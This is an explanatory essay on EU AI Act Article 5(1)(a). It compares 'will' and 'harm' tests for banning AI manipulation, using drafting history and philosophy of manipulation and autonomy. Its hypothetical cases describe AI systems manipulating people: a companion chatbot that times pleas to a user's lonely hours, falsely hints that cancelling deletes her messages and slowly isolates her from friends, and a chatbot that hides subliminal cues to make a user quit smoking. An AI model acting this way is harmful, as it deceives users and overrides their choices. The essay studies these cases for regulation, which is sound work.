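# Manipulation by AI: laws that ask whether a person's will was overcome and laws that ask whether harm was done

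## Where do the two tests come from, and what do they say?

Manipulation by AI is the use of an AI system to steer what people do or decide by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. The system may be a chatbot, a recommendation feed or a voice in a child's toy. Lawmakers who want to forbid such manipulation have described what is wrong with it in two ways, which lead to two kinds of legal test. Under a *will test*, a court or regulator asks whether an influence defeated or impaired a person's power to decide for themselves. Under a *harm test*, it asks whether the influence hurt someone or was likely to.

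The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both tests. Manipulation comes first in the Act's list of forbidden AI practices, as Article 5(1)(a). When negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, the European Parliament said in a press release headed *Artificial Intelligence Act* that the law would ban AI systems that "manipulate human behaviour to circumvent their free will". By itself, that wording is only a will test, because it doesn't mention harm.

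Unlike the press release, the article's current wording contains no reference to free will. That wording, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, covers techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause "significant harm" or are reasonably likely to. It is hard to see what significant harm a shopping assistant would cause by using hidden cues to sell one brand of tea over another, so the article probably does not ban this, though someone who had read only the press release might think it did. The difference matters to companies because the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Commission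 welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Article 3 of the Act defines about seventy terms, but it does not define manipulation, deception or subliminal techniques. Interpreting these terms therefore depends heavily on their ordinary meanings.

*Persuasion* is influence by reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. A friend who shows you two quotes for a new boiler and argues for the more expensive one because of its warranty is persuading you. *Deception* means causing someone to believe something false, usually on purpose, as when a seller winds back a car's mileage counter. *Coercion* means using a threat to remove someone's acceptable alternatives, as when a landlord tells a tenant to sign the new lease tonight or find the locks changed. The victim of coercion may understand the situation perfectly well.

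*Manipulation* is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it does to the will. Their accounts share the idea of influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, whereas persuasion engages it. Suppose a woman plans to move abroad, and each time she raises the subject her brother starts talking about their mother's health. Everything he says may be true, and he makes no threats, but he is using her guilt to keep her from thinking the move through.

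The categories overlap. Many writers treat deception as one form of manipulation, but Article 5(1)(a) names the two side by side and does not mention coercion.

The Act's preamble is worded more loosely than this. EU laws open with numbered paragraphs called *recitals*, which give the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles that follow, but a recital cannot create a prohibition by itself. *Recital 29*, which explains the manipulation ban, begins with techniques that "persuade persons to engage in unwanted behaviours" or that deceive people "by nudging them into decisions". Persuasion in the ordinary sense is legitimate, and a nudge, meaning a small change in how someone presents a set of options, need not deceive anybody.

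The ban applies to providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a sales chatbot and a furniture shop runs it on its website, the firm is the provider, the shop is the deployer, and the shopper who talks to the chatbot is neither.

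The earliest drafts of the Act used "user" for the business operating an AI system. Commission press releases used the same word for the people subjected to the AI, warning of systems that circumvent "users' free will". Parliament replaced "user" with "deployer" in the draft Act in 2023.

### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

In EU lawmaking, the Commission proposes a text. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend it and then have to agree on one version.

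The manipulation ban first became public through a leak in April 2021. The draft, which the BBC quoted in *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society*, would have banned AI that manipulates "human behaviour, opinions or decisions" and so causes people to act, form an opinion or decide "to their detriment". This was very broad, because it covered any technique, applied to opinions as well as conduct, and required only some detriment. The detriment requirement was still a harm test, though a weak one.

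The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), published on 21 April, was much narrower. Its ban applied only to subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" that someone deployed in order to distort behaviour materially, and that caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Financial loss did not count. The text set no condition about the quality of the victim's decision, although the restriction to subliminal techniques partly addressed this indirectly, since nobody can weigh a stimulus they cannot perceive.

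The European Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal that other manipulative practices affecting adults "could be covered" by existing law on data protection, consumer protection and digital services, which guarantees that people are properly informed and have "free choice" about practices that might affect their behaviour. So the Commission planned for the AI Act to deal with hidden influence that injures people, and for other laws to protect free choice more generally.

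The Council of the EU then rewrote the recital behind the ban in a compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Commission's recital had referred to an "intention" to distort behaviour. The new one covered systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting it, so the ban could apply even to a provider who had not meant to distort anyone's behaviour. It added that harm may build up over time and need not be intended, and it changed "likely" to "reasonably likely". The member states adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, which the Council announced in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). By then the article containing the ban also used the new phrases, though it still covered only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm.

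Parliament added the requirement of an impaired decision to the article. It adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its version of Article 5(1)(a), which the legal database EUR-Lex prints next to the Commission's wording, added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the subliminal ones. It also required that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and thereby cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This requirement is worded almost identically to one in the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The nearest thing to a will test in the AI Act is therefore modelled on a consumer law about buying decisions, not on a broader idea of free will.

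| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal only | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As in Parliament's text |
| Link to the distorted behaviour | "In order to" distort it | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Condition about the decision | None | Appreciable impairment of the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision | As in Parliament's text |
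| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| If no harm has happened yet | Harm is "likely" | Harm is "likely" | Harm is "reasonably likely" |
| Therapy | No exception | Exception for subliminal techniques in approved therapy, with specific informed consent | No exception in the article; recital 29 protects lawful medical treatment |

Replacing "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm" extended the test to other kinds of harm, and recital 29 now explicitly mentions financial interests. The change also raised the threshold, because the 2021 text had set no minimum degree of physical or psychological harm.

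Parliament's amendments also included a new article of principles for all AI systems. The opening principle called for AI that "respects human dignity and personal autonomy" and did not mention harm. The duty would have been weak, because operators only had to make their "best efforts" to follow the principles, which would have created no new obligations beyond the rest of the Act. The final Act does not include this article.

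For the manipulation ban, the negotiators mostly took Parliament's wording and added the Council's "reasonably likely". The European Parliament's 2024 entry in the same file, also headed *Artificial Intelligence Act*, records the 13 March 2024 vote as 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to read the ban.

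### Where "free will" comes in

The phrase dates from the day the Commission published its proposal. The Commission's press release that day, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), described the ban as covering AI that manipulates behaviour "to circumvent users' free will", and gave the example of voice-assisted toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. Within a day or so of the launch, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, used the same example but described the ban in terms of harm. She said it was aimed at systems that use subliminal techniques to cause physical or psychological harm, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021).

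The example of the talking toy can do so because it involves both wrongs, since a child's judgement is easy to bypass and the child is put in danger. It is an odd illustration of a ban on subliminal techniques, though, because a child can hear the toy talking. The neighbouring prohibition in Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, fits the case better.

In December 2023 the European Commission repeated the phrase, including the toy. Parliament's statement that month left out the toy, which was the only hint of harm. Parliament had already written "significant harm" into the article by then, so it probably left out the toy more to keep a bullet list short than to express a view of the law.

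Still, the phrase had an argument behind it. Paul Nemitz, a Commission official, explained it in an interview for *How to regulate manipulative AI?*, published by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute. He argued that European societies rest on the assumption that people are free and govern themselves, both individually and through democracy, and that manipulative technology puts that ability in doubt. Injury plays no part in this argument. The institute presents this concern as the basis of the Act. That may well have been the motive, but the Commission's 2021 article did not make the loss of self-determination a condition of the ban.

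Some of the idea did reach the recitals, but rather late. The recital on manipulation mentions neither autonomy nor free choice in the Commission's proposal, the Council's version of November 2021 or Parliament's version of June 2023. Recital 29 of the final Act describes techniques that subvert or impair a person's "autonomy, decision-making or free choice", and it also ties the prohibition to significant harm.

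People sometimes summarise the ban as one on AI that "overcomes human will", but the official statements use the verb "circumvent", and Article 5(1)(a) uses neither. Circumventing someone's will means going round it so that the person never has the chance to resist, as a subliminal image is supposed to do, whereas overcoming it means beating resistance that the person actually puts up. Recital 29 covers both, since it includes techniques people are not consciously aware of and techniques they notice but "are not able to control or resist".

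The EU has amended Article 5 once since then and left the manipulation ban unchanged. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). It adds two prohibitions, one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material and one on AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither requires proof of significant harm. The ban on intimate images depends on whether the person shown gave free, informed and explicit consent, so Article 5 now contains a prohibition based on a person's own choice alongside the manipulation ban.

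## What does it mean to overcome or impair a person's will?

EU officials talk about circumventing people's free will, which may be very different from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, the wording in Article 5(1)(a). A court applying a will test could ask whether the person was unable to resist the influence, whether the influence bypassed or subverted their reasoning, or only whether it left them less able to make an informed choice.

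Suppose Ana subscribes to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. One evening she tells it that she is going to cancel, and it talks her out of it. If a will test requires irresistible influence, she has a case only if she could not have cancelled after reading the companion's messages. If bypassing her reasoning is enough, it would matter if the software had held its plea, without her knowing, until an hour when she is usually lonely. If the test is about informed choice, a false hint that cancelling would delete her old messages might be enough.

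### How much each reading covers

Very few influences are irresistible. Philosophers who write about free will imagine some, such as direct engineering of the brain that rewrites most of what a person believes and wants. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle calls this global manipulation and distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation. His ten examples of the ordinary kind include charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk, and a determined person could resist any of them. Even subliminal messages, which are popularly thought to be irresistible, seem to be weak. According to Boine's doctoral dissertation in law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), they work only under certain conditions. For example, a flashed brand name may sway someone who is already thirsty and choosing between two drinks. A ban limited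 to irresistible influence would therefore cover mainly coercion and little of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

Bypassed reasoning covers more, but how much more depends on how literally one takes the phrase. Noggle points out that none of his ten tactics would qualify if it literally meant producing behaviour with no input from deliberation. A looser reading that counts any non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview, since a good suit is poor evidence of what somebody is usually like.

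Informed choice is the reading closest to the wording of Article 5(1)(a), and it is a matter of degree. It easily covers false claims and hidden fees. It would also cover a badly translated contract, which impairs the reader's choice though nobody is manipulating them, so a law that uses this reading needs a separate condition about the technique. It may also miss some plain cases of manipulation. A parent who buys a phone after three weeks of a teenager's nagging knows everything relevant about the phone, the price and the teenager's motives. One could answer that the *ability* to make an informed decision includes the ability to act on what one knows, and that nagging wears this down. That is a reasonable reading, but it shifts the test from information back towards resistance.

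### Hidden, faulty and careless influence

Much philosophical work on manipulation tries to explain what goes wrong when someone does deliberate, but under a bad influence. One popular answer is that the influence is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden in this sense if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Ana's companion fits the definition well if it times its plea using a record of her moods that she has never seen. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, which works in the open. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses this distinction.

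*Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) borrows a distinction between the content of a message and the intent behind it. If someone flashes pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond during a film, viewers can detect neither. If a tobacco company pays influencers to leave cigarettes lying about in their posts, teenagers can see the cigarettes but not the advertising campaign behind them. Cohen, a law lecturer, follows the philosopher Radim Bělohrad in holding that concealed intent makes an influence manipulative. This test suits chatbots better than one based on subliminal content, because everything a chatbot writes is visible on the screen.

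Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to popularise nudges, considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation, whether or not it is concealed. Cohen objects that "sufficiently" leaves too much to the taste of whoever is judging. This is a fair objection to a definition, but perhaps a weaker one to a law, since judges already work with words like "reasonable".

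Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion ought to fit the situation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, rates this as the most significant of the recent efforts to clarify the concept. Noggle's account handles trickery well, but nagging and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone. Noggle therefore added in 2025 that pressure also induces a mistake, since it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement.

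On Klenk's (2021) account in *(Online) manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a method of bringing that about without caring whether it shows the person any reasons for it. Their behaviour can be manipulative even when good reasons exist. A salesman may sincerely believe that you need the car and still be manipulating you if he would have used the same sales pitch even if it told you nothing about why you need it.

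Klenk's account is easier than Noggle's to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. It may settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them, even though no one at the company chose them or wanted users to hold a false belief. One can say that this isn't manipulation, since no one intended it, or that manipulation doesn't require intent. A less drastic option is to ask whether the designers took enough care over how the system influences people, which seems like something a regulator could investigate.

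All these accounts start from the influence or the influencer. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, whose work from the 1970s shaped the modern debate on autonomy, started instead from the person's relation to their own desires. Frankfurt distinguished having a desire from wanting to act on it. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it acts on a desire he does not want to act on, and to that extent his will is not his own. Dworkin similarly understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, describe a similar idea within the hidden-influence view, that autonomous people are competent to consider their choices and, on reflection, endorse the aims and reasons they act on.

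### Three hard cases

Klenk retells a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. He also believes she should feel guilty. Janice clearly sees what he is doing, and she cancels the trip.

Emotional appeals that inform, such as the photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, raise a different difficulty. Other influences work so slowly that the person comes to approve of the result. For example, an AI companion might be warm whenever its user spends the evening in and a little flat whenever she mentions friends. Two years later, she might say, sincerely and after some thought, that she prefers her own company.

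| What makes an influence manipulative | Mike's guilt trip | Lung photograph | Cultivated taste for solitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | No | No, its purpose is obvious | Yes, if she never noticed the pattern |
| It engages too little reflection | Probably | Depends how much is enough | Probably |
| The influencer aims at a state they regard as faulty | No, Mike thinks the guilt is deserved | No, if officials think the fear fits the danger | Only if the makers think her new taste is a bad one |
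| The influencer doesn't care whether it shows reasons | Yes | Only if officials would have used any picture that worked | Yes, if the makers cared only about time spent in the app |
| The person does not endorse the desire they act on | Only if Janice disowns her guilt | No, if the smoker is glad of the warning | No |

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can accept that Mike did not manipulate Janice. They say that he coerced her if she could not resist, and that otherwise she made her own decision for a bad reason. This is consistent, but Klenk shows that it makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence. A car salesman's appeal to your pride would be manipulation if you fell for it without noticing, but not once you saw through it, even though he did the same thing both times. Lawmakers might then prefer to teach the public to spot tricks rather than restrain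 the people who use them. Klenk also describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who had no plans for children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why, and starts to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk concedes that a regulator could avoid the salesman problem by asking whether the seller *tried* to hide the influence, but that test would not help Zaire.

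Mike is also a hard case for Noggle's 1996 account, because he is sincere. A parent who thinks the guilt is fitting isn't trying to make his daughter's emotions fall short of any ideal he recognises. The 2025 version handles the case better, provided Janice cancels the trip against her own better judgement. If she decides instead that sparing her parents the worry matters more than going, it is hard to say what her mistake was.

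The lung photograph is a counterexample to any rule that assumes emotion impairs reasoning. It works largely by causing fear and disgust, but the danger is real, and a smoker who feels that fear may understand the risk better than one who has only read the statistics. A law also cannot simply protect "information" and restrict "emotion". Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and a surgeon who gives both still has to say one of them first.

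Suppose one health ministry chooses the photograph for cigarette packets because it shows what smoking does, and another chooses it because it scored best in trials, and would have used an unrelated picture if that had scored better. The packets are identical, but Klenk's test has the awkward result that only the second ministry is manipulating smokers. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition; he suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. But if legislators who want to ban manipulation adopt a definition this wide, they need a further condition to pick out the objectionable cases, and harm is the obvious candidate.

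The cultivated preference is the hardest of the three cases for a will test because the user has no regrets and no sense of having lost a struggle, which are the usual evidence of an impaired will. Klenk and Hancock make a similar point with an imaginary self-improvement app called Breakthrough, which prompts its users to question their habits and social obligations until they fully endorse everything they do. Cordula, a devoted user, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and is content with that. Klenk and Hancock judge that the app has manipulated her even though she is autonomous. The example isn't ideal, because Breakthrough shows Cordula reasons and so would probably not count as careless on the account that Klenk published two years later, and because the claim that it manipulates her rests on what they call a "nagging sense".

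Their general argument is stronger. If Cordula endorses her new life, one can ask how she came to endorse it, whether the grounds for that endorsement are her own, and so on without end. Manipulation could have entered at any step. Dworkin saw this problem and required that a person's reflection be independent of influences such as manipulation and deception. This requirement gives the intuitively right answer about the companion, whose user reached her view under steady, unnoticed pressure. But to apply it, a court would already have to know which influences count as manipulation, which is what it hoped to learn from the idea of autonomy.

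### Buss's objection: manipulation leaves the choice in place

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. In a 2005 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that manipulators normally rely on their targets' ability to choose rather than taking it away. Mike's plan works only because Janice will weigh her guilt against her holiday and decide. Buss adds that an autonomous person would not necessarily reject manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate with behaviour that closely fits the description of manipulation.

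Against a test of irresistible influence, the argument that choice survives looks decisive. It is much less damaging to a test of informed choice. The buyer of a car with a wound-back mileage counter chooses that car, and nobody would call the purchase well informed. One can define autonomy so that false beliefs and pressure reduce it without abolishing it, which is one of the replies in the encyclopedia. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher whose work the entry covers, agrees with Buss that the target's agency stays intact, but he locates the wrong exactly there: the manipulator exploits people's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. On that view a will test should look for misuse of someone's judgement, not for its absence. (Whether such misuse is itself a harm is a separate question.)

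Her point about love is harder to answer. Defenders of autonomy can say that manipulation a person would happily accept is not wrongful, but then they must explain which kinds people would accept, and from whom. Ana might enjoy a little strategic charm from someone she is dating and resent it from a subscription service. Some impairment of judgement is part of ordinary life, so a legislative ban needs a threshold. Article 5(1)(a) sets one with the word "appreciably", though it is vague.

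### Boine's objection: the law assumes a rational chooser

Boine criticizes EU law, arguing that the AI Act assumes people are rational agents who will choose well as long as nobody withholds information from them or interferes with their senses. Her evidence includes a 2021 Commission staff paper. Like the explanatory memorandum to the proposed Act, the paper left practices such as exploitative profiling to other EU laws, which it described as "guaranteeing the free will and choice of people".

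Boine answers that people do not decide in this way. They have systematic biases, and irrelevant circumstances sway their judgements. Emotion and reasoning are entangled, and people often invent arguments for what they have already decided. If that is right, there is no clean rational process for an AI system to bypass, and a system can still steer a consumer who has read every disclosure. She thinks the mistaken view of how people decide led the Commission to concentrate on subliminal techniques, and that it leaves most adults with less protection than children, people with disabilities and others whom Article 5(1)(b) treats as vulnerable. This criticism fits the 2021 proposal better than the final article, which also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques used on anybody. Boine considers that wording too narrow as well.

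Her argument combines a claim about free will with a claim about rationality, and the two need different answers. Doubts about free will, which she traces partly to neuroscience, do not seem to matter much here. Even if earlier causes settle every decision, a patient who knows the risks of an operation is in a different position from one whose surgeon lied about them. Courts do not need a theory of free will to ask which patient is which, just as they do not need one to decide whether someone was fit to sign a contract. They need only a working notion of decision-making capacity, meaning whether the person could understand the options, weigh them and act on the result.

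Sunstein is similarly practical. He doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but argues that a law needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. Boine proposes dropping both the word "manipulation" and the harm requirement. Her rule would ban AI systems that use techniques or information unknown to a person when these are likely to lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made and that serves an operator's interests. A court would still have to compare what someone decided with what they would have decided otherwise, but Boine thinks judges can do this because consumer law already requires it.

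So the reply answers the worry about free will, but only part of the worry about rationality. Calling a will "impaired" compares it with a normal one, and everybody is biased, tired or sentimental some of the time. If a court compares Ana with an attentive adult who reads the terms and keeps her feelings out of it, the court is treating the picture that Boine criticises as normal. Cohen has a related complaint about the 2021 proposal, which sorted people into vulnerable groups and everyone else. Machine learning can find one particular person's weak points and adjust to their responses, so Cohen would have lawmakers treat anyone as potentially vulnerable. A court could then compare Ana with herself on a typical day. That seems fairer, but the best evidence of her typical day will often be in the company's records.

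Comparing someone with their usual self works worst when the influence is slow. After two years, the companion that discouraged its user from seeing other people has helped shape how she usually spends her evenings. Her decision to stay in tonight would match that pattern, so the comparison would show no impairment.

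## Are defeating a person's will and causing harm different wrongs?

A harm test may cover the AI companion that a will test misses. If its user has lost touch with her friends, a court could recognise that loss without deciding whether her taste for solitude is really her own, though it would still need evidence that the companion caused the loss.

Two tests can give different results in the same case and still target the same wrong, if one is just a cruder way of detecting it. An expert who speeds on an empty road breaks the speed limit but may not break a ban on dangerous driving, though both rules are aimed at danger. Cases where someone's choice was impaired but nobody was hurt, or where harm followed from an unimpaired choice, are more useful for telling whether the wrongs are different.

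| | Somebody suffers significant harm | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Something impairs the person's choice | A chatbot imitates a relative's voice and gets a pensioner to transfer her savings | A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to make a smoker quit |
| Nothing impairs it | Honest, well-argued diet advice ends in an eating disorder | A shop's chatbot compares two boilers fairly, and the customer is happy with the one she buys |

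Both tests condemn the voice scam, and neither condemns the boiler comparison. The argument is about the smoker and the dieter.

### The smoker who never agreed to quit

The smoker comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* of February 2025 (the Guidelines). The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier life and away from bad habits such as smoking. Users who quit may go through some physical discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers the discomfort temporary and unavoidable, and finds that the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it. It concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, so the ban does not apply.

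The example does not specify whether the users agreed to any of this, which matters. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the European Commission concludes that software that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it works transparently and users freely consent to it. By the same reasoning, a man who signs up for subliminal help with quitting is using the chatbot to carry out his own decision, so he belongs in the same cell as the woman with the boiler.

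Suppose instead that Tom goes to the chatbot about his insomnia. He likes smoking, knows the risks and has not decided to stop. The chatbot hides cues in his bedtime audio that put him off cigarettes, and within three months he has quit. (Real subliminal cues are probably too weak to do this, but suppose they worked.) By most measures Tom is better off, but someone else made a decision that was his to make, using a method he had no chance to refuse. If that wrongs him, a harm test will not detect that wrong.

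Some cases of this kind are less troubling. The Guidelines also mention security training in which an AI system sends employees fake phishing messages that exploit their biases without their knowledge. Someone who clicks on one might feel foolish, but few people would say the employer had seriously wronged them. So when an impaired choice hurts nobody, the person may have anything from a trivial complaint to a serious one.

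### The dieter who got good advice

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that uses sound reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily. The person then develops restrictive habits or an eating disorder. In their simpler example, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

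Nobody in these cases bypassed anyone's judgement, and it is not obvious that anybody did wrong. If the makers of the diet software knew that many of its users had a history of eating disorders, and never had the software ask about it, they were careless. Carelessness is a wrong with its own body of law, and it has nothing to do with manipulation. If they could not have known, the eating disorder was bad luck. Harm is therefore a loss that may or may not result from a wrong.

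The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) explains that Joel Feinberg, who wrote a four-volume study of the moral limits of the criminal law, understood harm as a setback to someone's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in. He thought that harm gave the state a good reason to coerce only when the setback was wrongful. Losing a tennis tournament sets back a player's interests, and a better product may drive a rival firm out of business, but neither setback is wrongful, so neither gives the state a good reason to step in.

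On Feinberg's account, a harm test is not enough by itself, because a court also has to know what made the setback wrongful, such as the deception in the voice scam. A will test can show this, which is perhaps the best defence of a law that requires both.

Feinberg was also interested in the reverse case. Feinberg (1990), in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, the last of the four volumes, examined so-called victimless crimes such as ticket scalping, commercial fortune-telling and the exploitation of people who consent to it. Feinberg rejected legal moralism, the view that the state may prohibit conduct just because it is immoral, even if it causes no harm or offence. In Feinberg's view only harm to others and serious offence to others are good enough reasons for criminal prohibition. A follower of Feinberg could therefore agree that the chatbot's makers wronged Tom and still say that this is no business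 of the criminal law. (The AI Act punishes with administrative fines, which are at least milder than prison.)

### Ripstein's harmless trespass

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks Feinberg's position leaves out a class of wrongs. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards retells Ripstein's main example. A man enters a stranger's home without permission, naps in the stranger's bed and leaves. Nobody ever finds out, and the nap has no discernible effects.

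In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) concludes that liberals should give up the harm principle, which in John Stuart Mill's original form allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He considers someone who sleeps in another person's bed without permission and does no damage. Ripstein holds that this harms nobody on any plausible conception of harm, but that any plausible version of liberalism will let the law punish it. He proposes replacing the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after another sentence of Mill's: "Over himself, over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Under this principle, the sleeper wrongs the owner by using what is not his without asking, even though the owner loses nothing.

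Mill's sentence mentions the mind as well as the body, and what happened to Tom looks like a similar intrusion. But while anyone who enters a house uninvited is trespassing, a friend doesn't need your permission to try to change what you want. Before a court could treat manipulation as a kind of trespass, it would have to know which influences count as intrusions, and theories of manipulation disagree about that. The comparison does support a narrower claim, that if someone has used Tom without his consent, the fact that he lost nothing by it does not excuse them.

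Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who defended a harm principle, made a similar point about manipulation. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Raz accepts the common view that manipulating people treats them as objects, and asks how this can be true even when the consequences are negligible. Raz answers that manipulation normally distorts people's decisions, and that a social convention has therefore developed in which manipulation expresses disregard or contempt, whatever its consequences. Raz allows exceptions to this convention. Grabbing someone's arm as they step in front of a car, for example, does not insult them. The smoking chatbot case differs from such a rescue because Tom already knew the risk and had not made up his mind about it.

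### If autonomy is an interest

Some people would deny that Tom's case was harmless. People have a stake in running their own lives, just as they have a stake in their health and savings. A setback can count even if they don't notice it. Edwards points out that an unnoticed trespass on someone's land can set back an interest in Feinberg's sense. If Tom has an interest in deciding for himself whether to smoke, the chatbot's makers wrongfully set it back, which is what Feinberg meant by harm. The will test would then be the part of the harm test that deals with harm to autonomy.

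El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, use terms that fit this view. They distinguish *process harm*, which lies in how someone influences a person, from *outcome harm*, the damage that results. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, as it did to the dieter, but in their scheme it never causes process harm. (They would count an argument in a language or jargon that the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.) Manipulation always causes process harm, because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, and it may cause outcome harm too. In these terms, the smoker's cell in the table is empty, because Tom suffered harm to his autonomy even though he escaped outcome harm.

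*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length paper that shares many authors with El-Sayed's. Its chapter on influence also has one section on how to evaluate influence and another on the harms that may arise from it. The paper's summary recommends that relationships with AI assistants be beneficial and that they preserve autonomy, and it would be odd to list both if either guaranteed the other.

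The term "process harm" is useful, but someone who uses it still has to look for the two wrongs separately, because evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Stretching the word "harm" like this can also make a harm requirement less meaningful. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law whom Edwards discusses, warns that a harm principle becomes vacuous if its defenders redefine harm whenever they meet a wrong they want to forbid. Article 5(1)(a) would have a similar problem if every appreciable impairment of someone's choice were already a harm, because its separate harm condition could then at most filter out the less serious impairments. The European Commission seems to keep the two wrongs apart. It gives protecting autonomy as part of the reason for the ban, but the main types of harm it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic.

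The argument from autonomy is more convincing for some cases than for others. Edwards describes a stricter view on which something harms you only if it diminishes your prospects in life, usually by taking away valuable opportunities or the ability to use them. On this view, an airport search is usually an indignity but not a harm, and one hidden cue about which tea to buy would not be a harm either. An AI companion that causes a woman to lose her friends, and perhaps the habit of making plans, would clearly harm her, without any special definition of harm. Lasting damage to someone's ability to run their life is as real a harm as a broken arm. But the stricter view doesn't count Tom as harmed, because he can decide everything else as well as before and his prospects have improved.

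A setback to autonomy may also be the wrong thing to look for. In a thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen compares two people who have the same welfare and exercise the same degree of choice, although one of them is a slave. Slavery is still evil here, so Dan-Cohen concludes that the evil must lie in something other than lost welfare or autonomy, and calls it a violation of dignity. Raz drew a different lesson from the case of a slave who would freely choose to do everything the owner commands. He held that independence from another person's control is itself part of autonomy.

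Whichever of them is right, a person can object to being controlled even if the control didn't change what they did. Suppose Tom was already going to give up smoking that week. The hidden cues would not have changed what he did, but the chatbot's makers would have treated him the same way. Article 5(1)(a) would not apply even without its harm condition, because it also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. The law's will test is therefore narrower than the moral complaint behind it.

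### The welfarist's reply

A welfarist holds that only people's well-being matters morally. On this view, manipulation is bad because it makes lives worse, and a test of whether a person's will was overcome is only a proxy for harm.

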